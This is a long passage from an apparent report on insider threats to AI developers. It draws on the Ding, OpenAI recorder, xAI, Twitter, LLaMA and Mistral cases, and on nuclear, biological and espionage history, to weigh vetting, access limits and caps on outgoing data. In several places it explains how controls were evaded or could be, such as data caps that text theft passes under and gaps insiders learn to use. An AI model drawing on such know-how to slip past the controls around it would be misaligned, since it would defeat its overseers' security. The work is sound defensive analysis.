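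The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus (which had invested in Zhisuan) and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

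### Which controls would have stopped Ding

Compartmentalization could have reduced what Ding was able to take, but it is hard to judge by how much because prosecutors and the defence described Google's access controls so differently. Prosecutors said in the indictment that only staff whose duties related to the trade secrets could reach them. The defence said that 160,000 people could reach "many" of the documents, not all, so both accounts could be partly true. Ding's own job covered much of the subject, so tighter limits would probably have reduced what he could take but still left him some of it.

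Better use of information that Google already had, or could easily have found, looks more promising. If Google had searched Ding's past transfers more fully when he came under suspicion on 8 December, it would have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. It could also have checked whether he had outside roles. By then Ding had been raising money for Chinese AI companies for about a year, and he had just pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference. A disclosure form alone would not have helped, since he was already breaking his employment agreement and was willing to sign a false statement.

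A cap on outgoing data, one of the main defences for weights, would not have stopped Ding. At 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages of plain text come to about 42 megabytes, though diagrams would make the real files larger. That is less than half of one per cent of the illustrative 10-gigabyte daily cap from the earlier calculation. A two-terabyte set of weights is nearly 50,000 times larger than the text. Ding's 19 months without detection are therefore weak evidence that he could have taken a large model the same way, but they show how easily the knowledge needed to build AI infrastructure can leave a company.

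### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with planting an audio recorder in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. No court has ruled on the allegation. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Alfozan joined OpenAI in 2025 after five years at Meta and described himself online as an engineering lead on its platform for AI agents. He was not authorised to enter the conference room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and business plans.

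No second affiliation has been established for Alfozan. He is a Saudi citizen, but nationality is not an affiliation, and the criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. Forlini reports that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI also said, while the investigation was still going on, that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

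An OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for surveillance equipment found the recorder on 30 September. Footage from nearby cameras showed Alfozan close to the room about half a dozen times that month. The company told the FBI and put a camera in the room. That camera allegedly recorded him on 5 October checking the place where the device had been. Investigators say that around the same date he left a bag containing his identification and a second recorder in another room.

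OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on 9 October, and the FBI arrested him the same day. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted of trying to intercept spoken conversations. Forlini sees Alfozan's return to the conference room after the discovery as a continued breakdown in security. But OpenAI was coordinating with the FBI over when to dismiss him, and the visit gave investigators some of their evidence.

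Regular sweeps were the control that worked. If the allegations are true, restricting the room to people with a reason to be there might have prevented the problem. Controls on the weights would not have helped, because a recorder captures research ideas and plans from conversation. A visiting researcher with no access to any model could do the same harm, so developers need to consider which rooms people can enter as well as which files they can open.

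### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had worked on training its Grok models, in federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok to personal storage shortly before resigning in July. Li had accepted a job at OpenAI. He was changing employers rather than holding two affiliations, but for a few weeks he had a similar conflict of interest, because he could still open xAI's files and already had a reason to favour a competitor.

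xAI said it discovered the copying in August, after Li had left, and that he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order limits possible damage while a case continues and does not decide whether anyone stole trade secrets. xAI also sued OpenAI itself. In February 2026 Lin dismissed its complaint in that case, with permission to file a new one, because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI.

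Faster review of unusual copying would have mattered most, since cutting off access on the day someone resigns is too late if the copying has already happened. According to the company's complaint, Li had sold about $7 million of xAI shares, which continuous vetting might also have detected. But many loyal employees sell shares, so treating every sale as a warning would produce many false positives.

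### Twitter employees and the Saudi government

An older case involved a hidden tie to a government but no second job. Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah worked for Twitter and had credentials for its internal systems. According to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded them between November 2014 and May 2015 to look up users' private information. Prosecutors said the two men received a luxury watch, cash and other benefits in return. An ordinary check for outside employment might have found nothing, because both men could work for the Saudi government without a Saudi job title.

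They allegedly passed on email addresses, dates of birth and IP addresses, which could help identify and locate people who had criticised the Saudi royal family. When Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah about his access to user accounts, he asked the go-between and others for help leaving the United States. He left the next day and resigned by email on the way.

By the time prosecutors filed charges in November 2019, they believed Alzabarah and the go-between were in Saudi Arabia. Only Abouammo has faced a jury. In August 2022 it convicted him on six counts, including acting as an agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five counts of fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The trial court scheduled a resentencing for June 2025. Abouammo then took his case to the US Supreme Court, so the verdict may not be final. The Court's *Joint Appendix*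 (2026) includes an appeal ruling from December 2024.

Twitter could have limited who could open private user details and required employees to record a reason for each search. The case also fits the judgement of RAND's experts that bribing an existing employee is easier than planting a new one. If the Saudis approached the two men after they had joined, vetting them before hiring would probably have missed the risk.

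### Weights leaked by authorised recipients

In the best-known leaks of model weights, the developers had distributed the files themselves, so no one had to break into their systems. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry whose applications it approved. Most of these researchers did not work at Meta, but each could hold a complete copy of the weights, which is the highest tier of access.

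About a week later, someone posted the files publicly. The leaker's identity has not become public, so it is unknown whether that person had a tie to Meta or a second employer. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already spread them widely. In July 2023, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that let almost anyone download the weights. In hindsight, that makes the leak look less harmful to Meta, though the company could not have reversed it.

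The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model on a public site, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch described it as a compressed and watermarked version of an older model. The customer was authorised to have the weights, but its employee had no permission to publish them. Mensch responded mildly in public, suggesting that the uploader might credit the company.

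The Mistral model illustrates RAND's warning that a thief may not need the full weight file. The leaked version was compressed but still worked well enough for people to notice its quality. A watermark, a hidden mark that helps the developer recognise its own model, can help trace a leak but does not prevent it.

Meta and Mistral could have best guarded against the leaks by running their models on their own servers and letting outsiders use them without receiving the files. This would have required more computing and given users less freedom. Background checks on recipients would have been a poor substitute, because many institutions held a copy of LLaMA and one careless or idealistic person at any of them was enough to leak it.

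### Confirmed thefts of weights

The International AI Safety Report, a 2026 assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with this finding if theft means taking weights from a developer that was trying to keep them in-house. The distinction matters more for assigning blame than for safety, because anyone who downloads a leaked model can run and alter it just as a thief could.

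None of the insider cases that developed in 2026 involved a confirmed theft of model weights. Ding's jury heard about infrastructure documents, and OpenAI reported no sign of missing weights. The Next Web notes that the White House has accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, but distillation trains one model to imitate another using its answers and doesn't require a copy of the weights.

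The absence of confirmed cases offers only limited reassurance, because copying can go unnoticed and a state that had obtained a model would have good reason to use it secretly. Google has far more security staff than most companies, yet it did not notice Ding's uploads for 19 months. Model weights are much larger than the files Ding uploaded, so their theft should be easier to detect, but only if the company measures outgoing data.

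### What prosecuted cases leave out

Court cases cover only people who were caught, some of whom were not especially careful. Ding, for example, pitched his company to an audience while still employed by Google. A more cautious insider, or one with help from an intelligence service, would be less likely to appear in court records. Companies may also dismiss insiders privately to avoid discussing their own security failures at a trial.

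Prosecutors' priorities also affect which cases become public. In April 2025 Chhabria indicated that he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges against Ding, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, a researcher who took the same files to a start-up in Canada might have faced a civil suit or nothing at all. Defendants' nationalities are therefore a poor guide to who steals. Prosecutions of university researchers over undisclosed foreign posts raise a similar problem.

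None of the five insiders openly held a second post. Ding hid his other roles, Li was changing jobs, the two Twitter employees allegedly worked secretly for a government, and no one has established a second affiliation for Alfozan. Juries have convicted only Ding and Abouammo. Five people are too few to show that open dual affiliation is safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that openly dual-affiliated people make up 5% of everyone with sensitive access and are no more likely than others to become insider threats. The chance that none of five known insiders is openly dual-affiliated would then be 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. If they were three times as likely as others to become threats, they would account for about 14% of cases, and the chance of finding none among five would still be about 48%. The court record is therefore too small to distinguish between these possibilities. Even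 a much longer record with no such cases would not prove that openness makes people trustworthy, because an employer that knew about a second post may have limited what that person could steal.

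## Inquiries into insiders in nuclear and biological research

Nuclear and biological laboratories faced hostile insiders decades before AI companies did. Official inquiries and historians have reconstructed several cases in more depth than a criminal trial usually allows, including what background checks found and how the employer responded. Klaus Fuchs, A. Q. Khan and Bruce Ivins were scientists with legitimate access. Khan worked for a subcontractor, so his case is the closest parallel to a researcher who reaches a frontier developer's secrets through a partner institution.

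### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Early in the Second World War, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham University, wanted his help with the theory of an atomic weapon. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls's recollection that security clearance was at first somewhat difficult, and that officials told him not to tell Fuchs what the work was about. Peierls objected that this kind of work could not be done that way. Fuchs received clearance and worked on the British bomb project from 1941, according to the UK government's history blog, *What's the Context?* (2020).

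MI5, the British domestic security service, had reports of Fuchs's communism and decided they did not matter much. Fuchs offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. If that date is right, a check before he was hired could have found a political risk but no spying. After the war he joined Britain's nuclear research establishment at Harwell. According to MI5's own account, *Klaus Fuchs*, the service then reviewed his record, including the pre-war allegations, and found nothing incriminating. Roger Hollis, who later ran the service, wrote that he could see nothing to suggest Fuchs was likely to be a spy, although Fuchs had by then been passing secrets for years.

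The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, divided its work so that most employees knew only their own task. This limited what Fuchs could learn at first. After he arrived in late 1943, he worked in New York on one method of separating uranium and saw little of the work on plutonium. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, where scientists could discuss the whole design. He joined the theoretical division, whose calculations drew on results from the groups studying the plutonium and the explosives. Theorists there could describe most of the finished bomb because their job was to fit the parts of the design together. Fuchs described it to his Soviet contact in 1945.

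Tighter control of documents would not have helped much either. When Fuchs had no copies, he wrote down equations and data from memory before meeting an agent, according to Max Perutz's *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books. The physicist who shared his office for two years suspected nothing. Back in Britain, Fuchs became known as a stickler for security and always voted to keep atomic information secret.

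Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, so the Fuchs case is more relevant to how a company might lose its training methods than to how it might lose a model. A research leader who combines results from many teams sees about as much of the whole project as a theorist at Los Alamos did.

American codebreakers, rather than vetting or colleagues, exposed Klaus Fuchs. They deciphered Soviet messages that described his meetings with a courier, and investigators identified him in 1949. He confessed after a series of interviews, and on 1 March 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Britain then introduced "positive vetting" for atomic work, partly to reassure the Americans. This was a more intrusive inquiry into a person's life and loyalties, though the most important warning about Fuchs had already been on file without it.

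### A. Q. Khan and the subcontractor

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with degrees from the Netherlands and Belgium, gained access to the secrets he later exploited by working for a contractor. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, West German and Dutch consortium. Urenco was developing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, after further enrichment, a bomb. Within a week of starting, Khan had visited the Dutch partner's advanced plant at Almelo, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

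FDO, the subcontractor that employed Khan, vetted him less strictly than the secrets at the Almelo plant required. He was cleared only for less sensitive work, but FDO let him visit the plant repeatedly. In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate German documents on a newer centrifuge, and he spent 16 days at Almelo doing so. In practice the plant relied on FDO to decide whom to trust, and FDO mainly needed a capable metallurgist. A declassified document at the National Security Archive, an American research institute, describes this as a "circuitous route" to top-secret technology.

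A stricter clearance might not have been enough. *Part 1* (2021), a non-proliferation website's summary of the Dutch inquiry, points out that vetting for access to classified information had a different purpose from schemes to stop the spread of weapons technology. An investigator could have found Khan solvent and law-abiding without asking what Pakistan might want from him. Timing was also a problem, because Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974, two years after FDO hired him and after India had tested a nuclear device.

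Dutch officials were worried about Khan by 1975, when FDO moved him away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan that December. From there, he and his intermediaries kept asking Urenco staff and contractors for more information, and he could still travel to the Netherlands because the seriousness of what he had done was not yet known, according to *Part 1*. In January 1980, the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that a Dutch working party had examined how well Dutch officials understood the significance of Khan's activities, and that Britain had its report in confidence, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of the British parliament.

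The Dutch government sent a version of that report to parliament in February 1980. According to that version, the working party could not conclusively establish that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on. In the secret version, from July 1979, officials concluded that Khan had been in a position to learn everything FDO knew about the technology, including an advanced centrifuge called the 4M, which the public version did not mention. The Dutch radio programme Argos revealed the difference in January 2005, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch archive on nuclear power.

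The two conclusions are compatible, because one concerns what Khan could see and the other what anyone could prove he took. A reliable log of the documents he opened might have helped prove what he took. Prosecutors announced a criminal inquiry in 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because they had no prospect of extraditing him. In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

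A university laboratory that holds a copy of a developer's unreleased model is in much the same position as FDO. It chooses students and visitors by academic standards, and each may gain access to another organisation's secrets. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers, which would have prevented the LLaMA leak, would also make the laboratory's own checks matter less. In June 1979 a British MP asked whether Urenco could supervise research that it handed to outside laboratories. According to Hansard, the three governments' joint committee decided that year to monitor more closely how each country applied the existing rules.

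A theft of weights would be worse in one respect than the theft at Almelo. Pakistan still had to buy centrifuge parts, including 6,200 steel tubes, and such purchases can alert other governments years after a theft. Someone with stolen weights needs only computers, which attract far less attention.

### The anthrax letters and Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001 someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation the FBI and prosecutors concluded that Bruce Ivins, a cleared researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

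The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators narrowed their search from more than 1,000 possible suspects. At first they assumed that anyone with access to the institute's containment laboratories could have obtained the strain in the letters. Steven Hatfill, who had worked there until 1999, had had that access, and in 2002 the public learned that he was a person of interest. By 2007 genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask, labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held it. Investigators then checked the alibis, notebooks, e-mails and technical skills of everyone who had, and said they could rule out all of them except Ivins.

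Separate rooms did not prevent the attacks, but knowing who could enter them helped clear an innocent man. Restricting access to model weights and keeping good records would protect honest employees in the same way, because an investigation could start with a short list of people.

The scientific evidence was weaker than the Justice Department suggested. At the FBI's request, a committee of independent scientists reviewed it for the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The committee's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that science alone could not settle where the spores had come from.

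The link to the flask depended on four mutations. The FBI collected samples of the strain from laboratories around the world and tested 947, of which eight contained all four mutations. All eight reportedly traced back to the flask, RMR-1029, according to *NRC*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. This was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The instructions for preparing samples were also too imprecise to ensure that every laboratory prepared them the same way. The powder could not have come straight from the flask, because someone would have had to grow more spores from a sample and purify them. The committee took no view on whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI replied that its case had always rested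 on the whole investigation.

A nine-member panel, mostly psychiatrists, separately reviewed Ivins's mental health after a federal judge, at the Justice Department's request, authorised it to study his sealed records. In March 2011 the panel called the FBI's case persuasive and said that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). CBS News' *Panel* reports that the history had not reached the institute because Ivins left it off his annual medical forms and background investigators did not follow up the clues he did give them. They could have asked for the records, since he had signed several waivers of his medical privacy.

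That was a failure of vetting whether or not Ivins sent the letters, and an easy one to correct. The panel's reading of his character deserves more caution. Its members knew whom the FBI blamed before they opened the files, and its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI. A study of one man also cannot show how many researchers with similar histories never harm anyone. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to profile a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed such a profile exists.

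### Why a biosecurity board rejected a national programme

The anthrax case led to calls for stricter checks on everyone who works with dangerous pathogens. US nuclear and chemical weapons programmes already had personnel reliability programmes, which can include background investigations, psychological tests, drug tests, credit checks, the polygraph and continuous vetting. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, considered whether to require a personnel reliability programme in every laboratory that handles "select agents", the pathogens and toxins under the tightest federal control. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against such a requirement.

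One reason was that the government had already tightened its rules after 2001. Anyone who wanted access had to pass a Security Risk Assessment, which checks a person's fingerprints and details against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. Approval lasted five years, and the FBI had begun to recheck names about every six months. Fewer than 1% of applicants failed. The board took this as a sign that institutions were screening out unsuitable people beforehand, or that the assessment deterred them. The low failure rate could be explained equally well by the assessment missing people whose problems had never been recorded in a database.

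The board's main objection was that it had found little evidence that further tests could identify a hostile insider.

| Check | What it can find | The board's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological testing | Major mental disorders | Detecting malicious intent is extremely difficult or impossible; most universities could not run the tests |
| Security clearance | Debts, drug use, foreign influence, past violations | Slow and expensive; none of these factors shows that someone would give in to coercion |
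| Credit check | Large debts | Means little in a group that runs from students to tenured professors |
| Medical examination | Whether a person can work safely | No evidence that it protects against insiders |

The board also thought a national programme could do more harm than an insider. Talented young scientists might choose fields with fewer rules, and research might leave universities or the country, which would weaken defences against the next outbreak. Isolating the remaining researchers from their colleagues might increase insider risk. At the board's public meeting in April 2009, the two-person rule had little support. Institutions that had tried it said it took a lot of staff time, and small laboratories had too few people.

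The board preferred to depend on managers who know their staff and colleagues who report concerns. It wanted institutions to speak to former employers instead of relying on letters of reference, and to let researchers under strain step back from dangerous work without stigma. The evidence for these measures was largely the opinions of people the board had consulted, and was not much better than the evidence for the tests it had rejected.

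The board's judgement had other weaknesses. Nobody had briefed it on how the anthrax investigation bore on personnel checks, and it decided two years before the panel described the missed medical records. Many of its members also came from the research community that the checks would have burdened. Stanley Lemon, for example, served on its working group while directing an institute at the University of Texas Medical Branch, which had a laboratory at the highest containment level. Such members knew the burden first-hand but had reason to weigh it heavily.

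Some of the board's reasoning does not apply to model weights. Most select agents occur in nature, so even perfect laboratory security would not cut off every source, whereas a secret model exists only where its developer has put it. Requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights would also take far less staff time than keeping two people in a laboratory all day. Other parts of the reasoning do apply. Someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and leave the stock apparently untouched, much as copying leaves the original weights in place. And if psychological tests and credit checks cannot identify a hostile biologist, there is little reason to expect them to work better on an AI researcher.

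The board also wanted the government to shorten the list of select agents or divide it by level of danger, so that the strictest rules would cover less research. In 2012 the government created a top tier of agents and required institutions to assess the suitability of people who worked with them, before and after granting access. The SL5 standard's personnel tiers follow the same principle.

### Lessons drawn from failures

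In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security specialists Bunn and Sagan compared failures at nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and other guarded organisations, and drew ten lessons for managers. Several of these lessons concern controls that AI developers are now considering.

Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on background checks, partly because criminals can force a loyal employee to help them. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the robbers seized the families of both. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. A two-person rule works only if at least one of the pair refuses, and both may comply if their families are threatened. In one database of insider crimes, about 10% involved several insiders. Yet none of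 the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Warning signs often go unreported or reach someone who does not act on them. Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, spoke to fellow union members about holy war, but apparently none of them reported it. Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed that the other was watching his messages to a radical cleric. A university and a company that share a researcher could easily make the same mistake.

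Insiders also learn the gaps in security. At one Russian nuclear institute, medical isotope work next door set off a sensitive radiation detector every Thursday, so staff switched it off that day and relied on a less sensitive one. Every employee could know which day to choose for a theft. Exempting regular backups or a weekly transfer from a cap on outgoing data would create the same kind of opportunity.

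Dramatic failures are a poor sample for judging insider risk, however. Bunn and Sagan chose cases that had gone badly wrong, and they acknowledge that serious insider problems are relatively rare. Thefts prevented by background checks seldom lead to inquiry reports. They also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or colleagues, but the share of worrying employees who go on to commit sabotage may be much lower. If, for example, 10 of 10,000 employees were saboteurs and 5% of the others caused similar concern at some point, a manager who investigated every concern would look at about 510 people, of whom roughly 500 would be innocent.

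Selection also weakens part of their argument about conspiracies. Two of the cases they had chosen to illustrate other lessons also involved more than one insider, which they find telling. But a plot by two trusted people makes a more memorable story than a lone theft, so it is more likely to be chosen. The 10% from the crime database is better evidence, though it also omits undiscovered crimes.

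Individual failures can still show what can go wrong. One bank robbery is enough to show that coercion can defeat a two-person rule, and Khan's visits to Almelo show that a partner's weak checks can expose the main project. Neither case establishes how often such failures happen or how much research an organisation should give up to prevent them.

Bunn and Sagan propose that nuclear operators analyse the causes of security incidents and share what they learn with each other, as they already do for safety incidents. Nothing comparable existed for security in 2014. Sharing these analyses would also improve the sample of cases. AI developers could keep a similar shared record, which would be more useful if it covered false alarms and thefts that a control stopped, as well as thefts that succeeded.

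## Espionage statistics and tests of screening

Two American research centres have spent decades collecting insider cases, one on spies and the other on crimes against employers. Their files describe the insiders who were caught, their motives and how they were discovered. An AI developer deciding how much to rely on personnel vetting would also need to know how rare hostile insiders are and how well a check can distinguish them from everyone else. The files provide neither figure, but scientists have measured the accuracy of one common check, the lie detector.

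### American spies since 1947

The US defence department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, who had betrayed Navy codes for two decades. Its researchers keep a database of American spies, built mostly from public sources such as press reports and books. Their first report, in 1992, covered 117 people. The fourth, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209.

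The database covers only US citizens, so Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, would not have qualified. It includes people convicted of espionage or attempted espionage, and people who defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence when there is clear evidence that they spied. The offences vary widely. For example, one CIA officer sold the names of trainees, and an emeritus physics professor let foreign graduate students work on a restricted Air Force contract.

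Herbig divides the spies by when they began.

| Finding | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Coercion was the only or main motive | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Had business or professional contacts abroad | 18% | 19% | 58% |
| Held no security clearance when spying began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
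| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. After 1990 this became almost as common a motive as money, partly because the database had begun to include more kinds of offence. Among the recent spies whose payments are known, 68% received nothing, though across the whole database about half of the unpaid spies had been intercepted before they could deliver anything.

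The database has no case since 1980 in which coercion was a main motive, yet RAND's experts gave an extortion attempt by a capable criminal group a 60% to 80% chance of success. Both can be true if few attackers try extortion. The database may also understate the danger for AI companies, because it excludes foreign citizens, who are more likely to have close relatives living under the government that wants the secrets.

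Business and professional contacts abroad are the closest item in the database to a second affiliation. They became three times as common among spies after 1990, and 19 of the 39 recent spies who had them were born in the United States. PERSEREC has no comparison group of loyal colleagues, so these figures do not show that such contacts make a person risky. If 58% of loyal colleagues had contacts abroad, the same share as among recent spies, having them would not change a person's estimated risk. If only 29% did, it would double the estimate, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. AI researchers commonly work with people in several countries, so the share among loyal staff at a frontier developer is probably high.

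Of the 62 spies without a clearance across all three periods, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access to classified material. Another ten used what they remembered from an earlier job. Limiting access to model weights to a few people would not stop an outsider from working through one of them.

### When insiders turn and how investigators find them

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders become active after joining an organisation, and that fewer join with hostile intentions. Ding fits this pattern, since he allegedly began copying files roughly three years after Google hired him. Ages in the PERSEREC database are also consistent with it, though age is only a rough guide to length of employment. Half of the spies who began after 1990 were at least 40 when they started, and none was under 20.

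Known cases may overstate how often insider spies turn after they are hired, because planted agents with professional training are probably harder to catch. But if most do turn after hiring, even a perfect check at hiring would miss most of them.

Investigators often took a long time to catch the spies. Of the 67 who began after 1990, authorities intercepted 19 before they passed anything on. Another 14 spied for less than a year, 22 for between one and five years, and 12 for longer. Monitoring has many chances to detect a spy who takes documents piece by piece for three years, but someone who copies a model's weights may need to succeed only once.

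Surveillance made up 36% of the known methods of detection in the recent cases, tips 22%, and telephone taps and confessions about 9% each. These figures are quite incomplete because agencies often conceal how they found a spy. Surveillance also usually follows an earlier suspicion, so its large share does not show what first drew attention to the person. The 22% for tips somewhat supports the biosecurity board's preference for relying on colleagues to report concerns.

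### Case files on crimes against employers

CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected records of more than 3,000 insider incidents since 2001. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on these records. The incidents include theft of intellectual property, sabotage, fraud, misuse of access, espionage, workplace violence and accidents. The work began with a study of banking and finance, so many of the cases may have little in common with a researcher copying a model.

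The collection includes a case only if a court has convicted the insider or found them liable. xAI's suit against Xuechen Li, for example, would count only if a court ruled against him. For its analysis of motives, Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* also leaves out incidents that ended in dismissal or a settlement. Most of the cases it uses come from federal criminal courts. These criteria make it more likely that the people in the files did what their employers alleged, but they also exclude incidents that companies handled quietly.

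Business surveys count crimes and incidents rather than the share of employees who cause them, so they don't provide a base rate. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which insiders were the known or suspected cause of 20% of electronic crimes. They also cite the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found in 2019 that 60% of the organisations it surveyed had at least 20 insider incidents a year. Twenty incidents would be a much higher rate at a firm of 200 people than at one of 200,000. Gardner and colleagues also include unintentional harm in their definition of insider threats.

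### Economic espionage prosecutions by ethnicity

Prosecutors charged Ding under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) covers the 276 defendants in the available cases brought under the law between 1996 and 2020. Court records do not normally state a defendant's race, so Kim's team inferred it from names and searched online when a name was ambiguous. They classified 137 defendants as having Western names, 104 Chinese names and 25 other Asian names.

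People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants up to 2008 and more than half from 2009. Among defendants with Asian names, 26% were never convicted or pleaded guilty only to making false statements or similar offences against the legal process, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. With roughly 100 or more people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

Kim concludes that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be falsely accused. The outcomes support only the weaker conclusion that prosecutors brought more cases against them that they could not prove. Some of those defendants were certainly innocent, and Kim points to several whom the authorities later cleared. But a failed prosecution does not always mean the accused did nothing, and American prosecutors may find it harder to obtain evidence in China. Kim's earlier *Prosecuting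 Chinese “Spies”* (2018), based on a random sample of cases with 187 defendants, found a similar gap and considered innocent explanations for it.

Kim and Herbig classify plea bargains differently, so the same court outcome can count as espionage in one study and as a possible false accusation in the other. Kim includes defendants who admit only to lying to investigators among those who may have been falsely accused. Herbig counts some people who pleaded guilty to lesser charges as spies if there was clear evidence of espionage, because prosecutors often accept such pleas to obtain information or keep secrets out of court.

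Kim carried out the research with the Committee of 100, which works for equal opportunity for Chinese Americans and had an interest in the result. However, the counts come from court records that others can check, and the gap in outcomes does not depend on the Committee's view of what caused it.

A company that used these prosecutions to decide whom to watch would copy investigators' priorities and put more innocent members of the same group under suspicion. Prosecutors alleged that 46% of defendants meant to benefit people or entities in China and 42% meant to benefit American ones, which contradicts the idea that most stolen secrets go to China. Only 3% of the cases involved secrets from academic research institutions.

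### Why the counts give no base rate

Calculating a base rate requires the number of hostile insiders and the number of people who had the same opportunity. Case collections undercount the insiders and don't record how many people had the opportunity. Herbig writes that other cases undoubtedly exist that have not become public, and more that nobody has uncovered. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations mistake this lack of evidence for a lack of risk.

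Counts of known spies also vary widely between sources. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019, against either the government or private organisations. It classed 583 as native-born Americans. Herbig's database has only 44 native-born Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015. The Cato list covers a few more years and includes people who had started earlier, but most of the difference must come from what each list counts as spying.

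Known cases allow only a rough estimate of how many clearance holders spy. Herbig's database includes 37 people who held a security clearance when they began spying between 1990 and 2015. If four million Americans held clearances during that time, about 1 in 108,000 was a known spy. Even if investigators missed nine spies for every one they found, the rate would be about 1 in 11,000, less than a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 used in the earlier calculations.

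Frontier developers cannot assume the lower figure applies to them. Everyone in the calculation had passed a government background investigation, and many clearance holders know little that a foreign state would pay for. The few dozen people who can copy a leading model would attract much more attention from foreign recruiters. The rate among them could be many times higher, but nobody has the cases or the headcounts to calculate it.

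### The polygraph and 10,000 employees

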